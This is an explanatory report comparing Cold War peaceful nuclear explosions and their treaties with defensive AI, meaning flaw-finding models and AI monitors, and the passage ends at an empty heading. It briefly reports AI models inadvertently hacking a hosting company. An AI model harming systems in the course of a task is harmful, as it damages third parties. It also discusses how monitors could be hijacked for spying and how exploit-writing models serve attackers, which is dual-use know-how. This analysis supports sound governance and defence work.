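# Defensive AI with offensive capability, compared with peaceful nuclear explosions

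## The two cases

A peaceful nuclear explosion is one set off for a civil purpose, such as digging a canal, freeing natural gas from dense rock or hollowing out an underground store. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran programs of these explosions during the Cold War, in the same decades that they negotiated limits on nuclear weapon tests. Civil nuclear explosives were nearly identical to weapons, so negotiators had to decide in each negotiation how to treat civil explosions.

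Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar problem. Models that find and repair software flaws can also exploit them, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems need skills and access that someone could misuse. A rule strict enough to restrain these dangerous abilities would also restrict the protective work that depends on them.

### Nuclear explosives for civil work

Peaceful nuclear energy usually means reactors, which split uranium slowly and give off steady heat that power stations turn into electricity. Reactors and bombs have materials in common, but they are different machines. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that this difference creates hard lines between peaceful and military uses, which make it much easier to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

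Civil explosions had no such line. Harold Brown and Gerald Johnson, two physicists who worked on the idea at the Livermore laboratory in California, called the reactor a symbol of construction and the bomb a symbol of destruction, and wondered what peaceful purpose an explosion could serve (Pell, 2023, *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*). The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* states that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of an explosive meant as a weapon and that of one meant for peaceful use.

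An explosive's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kt. The effect of a civil explosion depended on its yield, the rock and, above all, its depth. A fairly shallow explosion throws the ground outward and leaves a crater. At the Sedan test in Nevada in 1962, a 104 kt explosive 194 meters down moved more than 10 million tonnes of desert soil and left a hole about 390 meters wide. A much deeper explosion stays contained and leaves a cavity, which a company might use for storage, or a zone of broken rock through which gas can flow more easily. For the Gasbuggy test in New Mexico in 1967, engineers placed a 29 kt explosive almost 1,300 meters down to find out how much more gas a well would produce.

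Under the Soviet-American treaty of 1976 on civil explosions, whether a nuclear explosion was peaceful depended on its location and declared purpose, not on the design of the device. The treaty, in the copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, defines an explosive as "any device, mechanism or system for producing an individual explosion", which could equally describe a warhead. Its protocol counts every underground nuclear explosion outside the two countries' weapon test sites as peaceful and subject to the treaty. The negotiators also agreed that testing a new explosive was not a peaceful application and should be done at the test sites. "Defensive" is a similar label when applied to an AI model, since it refers to what somebody intends to do with the model.

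The American program began in the summer of 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency responsible for both reactors and bombs, set up Project Plowshare. The magazine Distillations traces the name to a quip by the physicist Isidor Rabi about beating old atomic bombs into plowshares, after the biblical prophecy. The planners' most ambitious aim was a sea-level canal across Central America. They also tried to free natural gas from dense rock, with energy companies paying part of the cost. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1996) lists eleven American field shots between December 1961 and May 1973, six to study cratering and five contained underground, with yields from 0.09 to 104 kt. The civil program also funded sixteen tests to develop the explosives themselves, more than half of its total of 27, and these took place at the Nevada Test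 Site, alongside the weapon tests. The government ended Plowshare in 1977, before anyone in the United States had put the technique to commercial use.

Soviet officials at first attacked the idea. In September 1958 their chief delegate at a Geneva conference, Vasiliy Emelyanov, called Plowshare a cover for weapon testing. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had its own program, Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy, led by the weapon designer Alexander Zakharenkov. It began on January 15, 1965 with a 140 kt explosion in the dry bed of the Chagan River in Kazakhstan, meant to create a reservoir, and soon outgrew the American program. Nordyke counts 122 explosions, using about 128 devices, for 13 applications, five of which reached industrial use. Yields ranged from 0.01 to 140 kt, with most between 2 and 20 kt. Geologists used 39 of the explosions to study the Earth's deep structure with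 seismic waves, and the gas industry used 25 to make storage cavities. The last explosion took place on September 6, 1988, and a halt to weapon testing the next year ended the civil program as well.

These totals are good but not exact. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* puts the Soviet total at 124 but warns that sources disagree, perhaps because of secrecy and because some tests involved several explosions at once. Nordyke wrote for Livermore, which had worked on Plowshare, and took much of the Soviet record from what Russian institutes published in the 1990s. No third country ran such a program, although India described its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion.

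### The treaties

A test ban is a treaty that forbids or limits nuclear test explosions. Five agreements, not all of them test bans, recur in the history of civil explosions:

- 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty: no weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and none underground that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, in the text at the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.
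- 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty: no transfer of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices by the states that have them, and no acquisition by the states that do not, which receive in return a promise of the benefits of peaceful explosions.
- 1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty: no American or Soviet underground weapon test above 150 kt, with peaceful explosions left to a separate agreement, under Article III in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*.
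- 1976, Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty: no single American or Soviet civil explosion above 150 kt, and no group of them above 1,500 kt in total.
- 1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: no nuclear explosion at all, whatever its yield or stated purpose, in the summary that Corden (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, gives.

The US government delayed ratifying the 1974 treaty because it would have been incomplete without the 1976 treaty, according to a 1976 White House paper in the Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. Both treaties entered into force only on December 11, 1990, two years after the last civil explosion anywhere, though the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to observe the limits in the meantime. The 1996 treaty is still not in force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal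 to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), it had 179 parties in September 2026, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it had not done so, including the United States, Russia and China.

An exemption is a clause that permits, for a stated purpose, an activity that a rule otherwise forbids. Article III of the 1974 treaty exempted peaceful nuclear explosions until the 1976 treaty covered them. Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others comply. For peaceful explosions, it included seismic monitoring, site visits and nearby instruments that measured the yield.

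### Two kinds of defensive AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers, including Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, use the term only for highly capable models whose abilities could severely endanger public safety. The wider sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given model is dangerous and to whom. Because these models are general-purpose, the one that drafts letters and summarizes contracts is often the same one that reads and writes computer code.

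Suppose an online shop shows each customer an order page with the order number in the page's web address. If the software never checks who is requesting the page, anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's name and home address. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability, such as a short program that runs through all the order numbers and copies every page. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, in this case by adding the check. An honest engineer who suspects the flaw will probably test for it by trying a neighboring order number, which is the same attack on a small scale.

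Automated cyber defense is the use of AI to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities, or to detect and respond to intrusions. In a prominent example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on April 7, 2026 that it would give a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

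One of these flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities into an exploit that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched these flaws. Until they did, the OpenBSD finding was as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and the Linux exploit was more useful to an attacker.

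Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. This approach is called gated access, in which a developer releases a model, or its strongest abilities, only to users it has vetted. On October 6, 2026, the company expanded the arrangement to three tiers, through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The tiers sort users without changing the models' underlying abilities.

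The other kind of defensive AI is the AI monitor, an AI system that watches other AI systems, or the development of AI, for forbidden or dangerous conduct. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, repair its billing software overnight. A second model would read each command the agent issues and halt the work if the agent started copying customers' passwords. To be useful, the second model must be able to recognize an attack, have access to the company's private material and have the power to interrupt the agent.

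Governments could also use monitors to check compliance with agreements between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow certain AI infrastructure and capabilities only under international supervision. Human inspectors could not read everything that a large data center records, so AI might do part of the task. Mythos Preview, which secures software, is dangerous mainly because of its capabilities. A monitor's access to information adds another danger, since someone who took over the monitor in a rival's data center could use it to spy.

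### The question

Can a rule allow a useful activity that needs the capability it restricts, and still prevent what it was written to prevent? A test ban that let weapon designers continue their work by calling it canal-building would still exist on paper, but it would not restrain weapons development.

Nordyke asks how a ban on weapon tests that permits civil explosions can keep those explosions from yielding knowledge useful to weapon designers. Governments have answered this question differently. In 1963 they put both kinds of explosion under the same prohibition. In 1976 Washington and Moscow allowed civil explosions, with a limit on yield and with inspection. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a Livermore report from the 1980s, records a stricter American position that a comprehensive ban would have to cover all such experiments because any of them might advance weapons research.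 The 1996 treaty text takes the same approach.

For AI, the rule might limit who may use models that can write exploits. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software would want such a model to find mistakes in their own code. If the rule lets them have it, a criminal may pose as a volunteer to get access. If it doesn't, the mistakes remain, and anyone with a comparable model from another source could find them. The same dilemma arises for monitors, where the risk comes from access to private systems rather than from exploits.

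The severity of the dilemma depends partly on distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell the permitted form of a technology from the forbidden one. Poor distinguishability explains the broad wording of the 1963 test ban. The commentary *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes Acting Secretary of State Ball, who told President Kennedy that the ban covered peaceful explosions because, without additional controls, they were difficult to tell from weapon tests. Hickey (2024), one of the works that Hatz reviews, uses a later missile treaty to argue that future verification will need clearer technical differences between permitted and restricted AI systems.

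Integration, or how deeply a technology is built into ordinary civil and military life, also matters because it affects how much an inspection exposes. Foreign inspectors at a civil nuclear explosion could have examined one hole in the ground and the equipment around it, and learned little else about the country. A frontier model may share computers with its owner's other products and customers' private data, so an inspector who looks closely at the model may see much of these as well.

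Almost nobody seems to have compared these two cases. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on topics from the secrecy of the wartime bomb project to international inspection and power station safety rules. Peaceful nuclear explosions do not come up in the review's discussion, and no direct comparison appears to have been published since. The gap is a little surprising because civil nuclear explosives, like AI, had no sharp line between civil and military use. The lack of such a line in AI is a standard objection to nuclear analogies, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article also raises it.

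The comparison therefore has to rest on two separate records, the treaties and test histories of peaceful nuclear explosions and the current practice of AI developers and governments. Where a published author has drawn a parallel, this report names that author. The remaining parallels are inferences, and a reader may reject them while accepting the facts about both cases.

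## Why the defensive tool can also attack

### What a civil explosion taught its designers

A nuclear explosive that digs a canal has to go off near enough to the surface to throw the ground aside, and some of its radioactivity escapes with the soil. Much of that radioactivity comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. In a thermonuclear explosive, a small fission explosion ignites a second stage in which light atoms fuse, and fusion leaves almost no long-lived radioactive products. Plowshare's designers therefore tried to get as much of the energy as possible from fusion. They had another reason to do so after the 1963 test ban, which forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border.

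Nine of the program's sixteen device tests, between 1963 and 1970, served this purpose. Nordyke reports that they led to a cratering explosive that would release the products of as little as 20 tons (TNT equivalent) of fission. Soviet designers worked on the same problem, and the fission stage of their Chagan explosive reportedly supplied only 5 to 7 of its 140 kilotons. For gas wells, the American program developed a different explosive, less than 200 mm across to fit down a narrow hole. It produced very little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that gets into the gas.

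Nordyke argues that learning to design better civil explosives would directly help in designing better weapons, even though civil and military designers may want devices that differ in size, weight and the radiation they give off. A designer who finds out how small the fission stage can be and still ignite the fusion stage has presumably learned something about thermonuclear warheads too.

Calculations may support a designer's idea of this kind, but only a test can settle it. Engineers can set off the new device in a shaft at a canal site and see whether the yield is close to the prediction or well below it. Chemists can also analyze microscopic particles of the debris. In Nordyke's view, the yield or the debris could be enough to prove many new ideas, "but only to those who designed the device". A foreign observer at the site would see the same crater, and might even measure the same yield,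 without knowing which idea the test had confirmed. Banning measuring instruments from civil sites would not have solved the problem, because the designers needed so little information.

This worry is strongest under a complete ban on weapon tests, when a civil explosion would be the only way to try out a design. While the two programs ran, both governments could legally test weapons underground, so they had little reason to disguise a weapon test as a civil project. But the civil and military work was close enough for knowledge to pass between them. The Soviet Union carried out 40 tests to develop explosives and techniques for its civil program, all at its weapon test sites. It fired several of them at the same time as weapon tests in the same tunnel complex.

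Seven explosions at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, raise the suspicion that some of the traffic went the other way. Between July 1976 and October 1979, the ministry in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons set them off in a salt dome, with yields from 9.3 to 103 kt. Nordyke lists them with experiments on making heavy elements, but the Russian authorities had not explained their purpose when he wrote in 1996. He considers three possibilities:

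- The ministry wanted a stock of underground cavities in which it could later produce material for reactors or bombs. The wide range of yields, and so of cavity sizes, fits this poorly.
- The explosions were weapon tests moved from the usual site at Semipalatinsk, which would explain the range.
- They were both, weapon tests that left useful cavities behind.

Nordyke also points to a Russian list that records one of the seven as two separate explosions, which he takes as support for the second possibility. This evidence is circumstantial. Nordyke was a specialist from an American weapons laboratory and had Russian publications to work from, but seventeen years after the last explosion he still could not tell whether the seven had been civil explosions.

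### The same steps in software

Finding and fixing a software flaw takes five steps, whether a person or a model does the work:

1. Read the code.
2. Suspect a flaw.
3. Prove it, by writing an exploit and running it on a test copy of the software.
4. Write a patch.
5. Ship the patch, so that users can install it.

An attacker takes the same first three steps. Then the defender writes a patch, while the attacker runs the exploit on somebody else's machine. Until then their work can be identical line for line, so a record of it would not show which of them produced it.

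Defenders need the third step because suspicions are often wrong. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source software. Anthropic reports that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent deserved such a high rating. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, also receive many poor AI-written reports from other people. A working exploit is probably the quickest way to persuade them that a report deserves their time.

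Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It then built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital identity documents that software checks to confirm a website is genuine. With a forged certificate, a fake bank site would have looked legitimate. The library has since been patched, but before then, the exploit that proved the flaw was real could also have been used to rob bank customers.

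Some defensive work needs less of an attack than this. To confirm the OpenBSD flaw, a defender only had to crash a test machine. Maintainers could have patched each of the Linux flaws separately without seeing the exploit that combined them, which mainly showed how serious they were together. Anthropic also sends some unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. So a defender can sometimes skip the third step, though this leads to more false alarms.

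An exploit shows whether a suspected flaw can be used, much as a test explosion showed whether a new design worked. But the result of a civil explosion was useful only to the people who had designed the device, whereas an exploit works for anyone who has a copy. A government that permitted civil explosions had to worry about what the other side's designers were learning, and a company that permits bug-hunting has to worry about theft as well.

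The two cases also differ in when the dangerous capability appears. Weapon designers would have learned from civil explosions, so a ban would have kept them from gaining that knowledge. Mythos Preview could write exploits before anyone had used it to secure software. Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's general skill in coding and reasoning, which suggests that banning its use to find bugs would not remove the ability.

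A benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which developers score their models, may be AI's closest equivalent to a nuclear device test. Anthropic has supported two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that measure how well a model develops exploits. Defenders can use the scores to anticipate attacks, but a less careful developer could equally use them to check whether a new training method had produced a model better at attacking.

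Other companies' models raise the same problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company said it would soon release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. Models can also attack without anyone intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The 1976 treaty relied partly on declared purpose to identify a peaceful explosion. That test would not have caught this incident, because nobody had a hostile purpose to declare or conceal.

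### When there is no quick patch

The flaw in wolfSSL was a mistake in one library's code. A weakness can also lie in the mathematical method the code carries out, and the search for such weaknesses is called cryptanalysis. Patching one program does not help in that case, because every program that uses the method has the same weakness.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) reports two such results from Mythos Preview. The first concerns HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a symmetry in the underlying mathematics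 that halves the effective key size.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove much of the scheme's appeal.

The second result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data. The version studied here scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers attack weakened versions with fewer rounds to judge how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best earlier attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still only theoretical, because it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses.

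How the model found the attack is more worrying than the attack itself. At first it responded that nobody could improve on the existing work. A researcher told it to keep looking for something new, and gave it only three substantive prompts over three days. The model took about a week in all, while two researchers who were not cryptographers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. Original cryptanalysis used to require rare expertise, which limited both attackers and defenders, but that limit now seems much weaker.

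Neither result endangered anyone, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES was unaffected. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and later published the attack with demonstration code. It also asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness in a system that people were already using.

On December 2, 2026, three US federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the three bodies said in their joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day.

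Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any affected algorithm in the statement.

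Reports conflict on what the government asked for. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. By VandeHei's account, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. But on December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing these stories. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

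Fixing such a weakness means replacing the method everywhere, which takes far longer than applying a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had planned to take several years. Organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will presumably need longer. If the weakness affects encryption as well as signatures, eavesdroppers could become able to read messages they have already recorded, however quickly the messages' owners switch.

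During the transition, most defenders only need to know that they should switch. The details of the attack wouldn't help them much, but would help an attacker a great deal. This is probably why the companies endorsed the government's warning but restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they would strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Anthropic had published its work on HAWK, which required much the same skill, because nobody depended on HAWK yet.

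The companies acknowledge that secrecy has a limit. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A ban on nuclear explosions forbids a physical event that shakes the ground, whereas a rival laboratory can do cryptanalysis on its own computers without giving any comparable sign.

### Telling the two uses apart

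In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that countries find it easier to cooperate when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because each can then protect itself without alarming its neighbors. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control by Vaynman and Volpe, adapted this idea to the line between civil and military uses of a technology. Civil nuclear explosives raise the problem of telling civil uses from military ones. Flaw-finding models also raise the problem of telling defense from attack, because both the attacker and the defender may be civilians.

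The two measures are distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability depends on a technology's physical features, how much its civil and military development overlap, how people deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more inspection an agreement needs. Integration tends to rise as a technology gets cheaper, and the more integrated the technology is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector could learn.

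An agreement is least likely when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and put cyber weapons in it. They describe nuclear technology as hard to distinguish but narrow in its uses, which helps explain why countries have accepted intrusive inspections of it. They did not rate civil nuclear explosives or the specific AI tools below, so the ratings in this table are inferences from their definitions.

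| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear explosive | Very low: the device could equally be a weapon | Low: a few laboratories and test sites, and isolated civil projects |
| Flaw-finding model | Very low: attack and defense share the first three steps | High: the same model does ordinary work for many customers |
| Patch-only tool | Medium: it supplies a repair, but the repair can point to the flaw | High: it reads its owner's private code |
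| Intrusion detector | Fairly high: it searches records for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm | High: it sees much of what happens on a network |

A patch-only tool would give its user a repair without an exploit. Anthropic's Claude Security comes close, since it scans a company's code and proposes fixes. The restriction helps, but a skilled reader can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. This is one reason the software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details of a flaw. The restriction also applies only to the tool, so someone with unrestricted access to the underlying model could ask it for the exploit.

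Intrusion detectors are the easiest AI tools to defend as purely protective, because they do not need to break into anything. But like AI monitors, they need broad access to data, which can be used for spying. A rule that favored detectors over flaw-finding models would therefore reduce the danger of attack but not of spying.

On these ratings, civil nuclear explosives and flaw-finding models share the problem of distinguishability but differ sharply in integration, which weakens the case for copying nuclear inspection directly. AI can also be converted to attack faster. An army would need a means of delivery, and perhaps a lighter design, before it could use a civil explosive, whereas a user can switch a model from defense to attack with the next instruction.

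The hardware is easier to observe than the software. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the two measures to the large clusters of chips on which companies train frontier models. These clusters need power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain, which outsiders can look for much as they look for missile silos. But a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. Daley finds this closer to biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector might establish that a company had trained a very large model without learning whether anyone would use it to patch software or to attack it.

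### What a patch destroys

A critic could accept all of this and still reject the nuclear parallel. Once every user has installed a patch, the exploit no longer works, so a successful defense removes a means of attack. Civil nuclear explosions eliminated no weapons and, if anything, helped designers build better ones.

AI compares favorably with nuclear explosives here because finding and fixing software flaws can leave fewer for attackers to use, whereas digging craters with nuclear explosives did not make the explosives less dangerous. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video inside countless other products. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Any attacker could have found the flaw in that time, but it has now been fixed. Anthropic expects that models of this kind will eventually let developers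 catch most such mistakes before release. If developers remove serious flaws faster than they create them, the ability to find flaws will gradually become less useful to attackers.

But users benefit only after they install the patch. A serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds in open-source software takes two weeks on average to patch, and in May 2026 most of those that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Users may also take a long time to install a patch, and some devices that contain wolfSSL will probably never receive the update. Since models have made finding flaws much faster than fixing them, the number of known but unpatched flaws can rise before it falls, and a list of them would be extremely valuable to a thief.

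A patch also leaves the model's skill unchanged. Repairing OpenBSD does not prevent Mythos Preview from finding another flaw there, or in a hospital's records system that no defender has examined. The nuclear parallel holds up well here, because critics of civil explosions worried less about the spent device than about what its designers had learned and could use again. A model's skill is easier to pass on than a designer's, because anyone who obtains the model's files can copy them. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that none, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

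The strength of the objection therefore depends on how quickly the people responsible can repair a flaw and get the fix installed. A company that scans its own code can often do both itself, and Anthropic found that this was largely why its business customers patched faster than open-source projects. For these companies, the dangerous interval may be short enough for the tool to clearly benefit defenders more than attackers. Volunteers who maintain a library used in other people's products have less control over when a fix is installed, and for a weakness in a widely used cipher the interval could last for years.

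## What the programs delivered and what they cost

An exemption for a dangerous tool is justified only if the benefits of the permitted work outweigh the risk. Plowshare's supporters promised canals and plentiful natural gas, and Soviet planners also promised reservoirs and underground storage. Developers of AI models that find security flaws promise software with far fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. Outsiders can compare these promises with the results, but in both cases most of the figures come from the organizations that did the work.

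### Canals and gas in the United States

In 1962 Plowshare gave up a plan to blast a demonstration harbor in northern Alaska, and almost all its excavation research then went into the Central American canal. In 1965 President Johnson appointed a commission to study the canal. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of a US government report, gives the engineering estimate that a route through Panama would take about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons. People would have had to leave an area of 16,000 square kilometers, about a fifth the size of Panama, and stay away until several months after the last explosion.

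The experiments never came near that scale. An average canal explosion would have yielded 480 kt, more than four times as much as Sedan, while all six cratering shots together yielded about 146 kt. The shots did answer some engineering questions. Sulky, a very small explosion set deep in granite, raised a mound of broken rock instead of leaving a crater. Buggy, a row of five 1.1 kt explosives 46 meters apart, was the closest the program came to digging a stretch of canal.

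Schooner, a 30 kt explosion in wet rock in December 1968, released radioactivity beyond the test site, and the government approved no more crater tests. The 1963 test ban was also an obstacle to the canal. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had testified that year that a project of that size in a small country would be impossible without renegotiating the treaty. The canal commission delivered its final report in December 1970, and the excavation work ended soon afterward.

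The three gas shots did what their designers intended. By Nordyke's figures, Gasbuggy raised its well's output six to eight times, and Rulison (1969) and Rio Blanco (1973) raised theirs ten to fifteen times. But the cost discouraged gas companies from going further. The government first asked industry to pay half the field costs, then 90 percent after Gasbuggy. A company would also have had to treat hundreds of wells over several decades to make the method profitable.

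The gas also contained tritium. Cooking in an unvented kitchen with gas that contained 0.01 microcuries of tritium per liter would have added less than 1 percent to a person's natural radiation dose. Gasbuggy's gas at first contained 70 times that concentration. Rio Blanco used a cleaner explosive, so its gas contained only about three times the 0.01 microcurie level, and planners expected the dose from commercial gas to stay below 1 percent of the natural dose. But by the early 1970s it was clear that the American public would probably not accept a product with any added radioactivity.

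### Soviet uses and their alternatives

The Soviet program got further, and some of its methods became ordinary industrial tools. For most of these methods, though, engineers already had an alternative. The table compares the results Nordyke reports, including those of the American gas shots, with the alternatives.

| Use | Result | Conventional alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Canals and reservoirs | No canal; the Chagan reservoir still supplies water for cattle | Ordinary excavation, at two to three times the cost by Soviet estimates |
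| Oil and gas wells | Output up 40 to 80 percent in oil fields, and six to more than twenty times in gas wells | Fracturing the rock with fluid, or injecting water or gas, which failed in some fields |
| Seismic sounding | Profiles of the Earth 200 to 300 km deep | Chemical explosions, which reached 30 to 40 km |
| Storage in salt | More than 800,000 cubic meters of space; 6 of 23 industrial cavities lost to water | Corrosion-resistant tanks on the surface, which were expensive |
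| Runaway gas wells | Four closed, one failure | Possibly techniques then available in the United States |
| Toxic waste disposal | Two sites that worked for years | Ordinary injection wells, which this waste would have clogged |

The best case for the explosives is their use in closing runaway wells. One well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan had burned for almost three years and was losing more than 12 million cubic meters of gas a day, enough to supply a large city. Engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed about 35 meters from the well deep underground. On September 30, 1966, they set off a 30 kt explosive there to squeeze the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. They closed three more wells with nuclear explosives by 1972. The fifth attempt, in northern Russia in 1981, failed, perhaps because data on the well's position were poor. Nordyke thinks American techniques might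 have closed the four wells without a nuclear explosion, but every method Soviet engineers had tried at Urtabulak had failed.

For seismic sounding, geologists laid out portable seismometers in lines 1,500 to 4,000 km long and recorded how the shock from each nuclear explosion traveled through the Earth. The Russian atomic energy ministry credits the data with confirming about twenty deposits of gas and related fuels in Siberia. Nordyke is more cautious and expects the data to be mainly of scientific value. That seems right, since oil and gas lie in the top few kilometers of the crust, which chemical explosions could already reach.

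The storage cavities held gas condensate, a liquid fuel that at some Soviet fields contained enough hydrogen sulfide to corrode ordinary tanks. At Vega, near Astrakhan, the program made fifteen cavities in salt, which reportedly let the gas field start up sooner. Operators filled seven with condensate and used two for waste. The six left empty began to shrink in 1987, losing up to 40 percent of their volume, and water got into five of them. According to Nordyke, almost half of the salt cavities at Vega and the experimental site at Azgir failed. Water in a cavity dissolves radioactive material from the walls and floor, which makes the cavity a source of contamination.

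Other projects produced little. Soviet planners wanted to use several hundred nuclear explosives to dig a canal that would carry northern river water toward the Caspian Sea. In 1971 they detonated three at once in wet ground on the route. The explosions opened a trench 700 meters long and 340 meters wide, but the sides slumped and left it only 10 to 15 meters deep. On the Kola Peninsula, two nuclear blasts helped a mine extract almost 400,000 tons of phosphate ore, but in 1994 the ore was still there because no one had built a road to haul it away.

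### Radioactivity and the sites left behind

Plowshare's first field explosion, the 3 kt Gnome test in New Mexico in December 1961, was a public failure. The United States had invited observers from every member of the United Nations. Shortly after the explosion, the seal in the access tunnel leaked and a cloud of radioactive gas escaped.

The Soviet releases were larger. About a fifth of Chagan's radioactive products reached the atmosphere, and American and Japanese instruments detected some of them over Japan. In 1978 a seismic explosion in Siberia, Kraton-3, melted the frozen ground around its shaft and blew out gas and particles, which the wind carried more than 150 km over uninhabited forest and tundra. Nordyke counts 26 sites where radioactive gas escaped, mostly when workers drilled back into a cavity or used it.

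Two nuclear explosions at the Grifon oil field, near the city of Perm, raised output by 50 to 60 percent. Cesium and strontium from the explosions later appeared in nearby holes, and according to a Russian academician whom Nordyke cites, the contamination spread to about 65 production wells within a decade. The atomic energy ministry reports few other problems there, but it confirms that the region's refineries will not take the oil.

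The ministry also reports that radiation outside the immediate industrial areas is close to natural levels nearly everywhere, which may well be true. But the ministry's predecessor ran the program in secret and seldom told nearby residents what was happening, and Nordyke found the Russian public ready to believe the worst.

James Schlesinger, who joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1971, pointed out that civil explosions would matter to a national economy only if companies used them widely, which would leave radioactive material underground in many places. Better engineering could not remove this problem. Russia now has more than 100 such sites, which somebody must restrict and monitor indefinitely. A few emergency closures of gas wells avoid most of this problem, but they are too few to matter much economically.

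A repaired software flaw leaves no site to guard. Repairing flaws at scale is difficult because people have to check, write and install the patches.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

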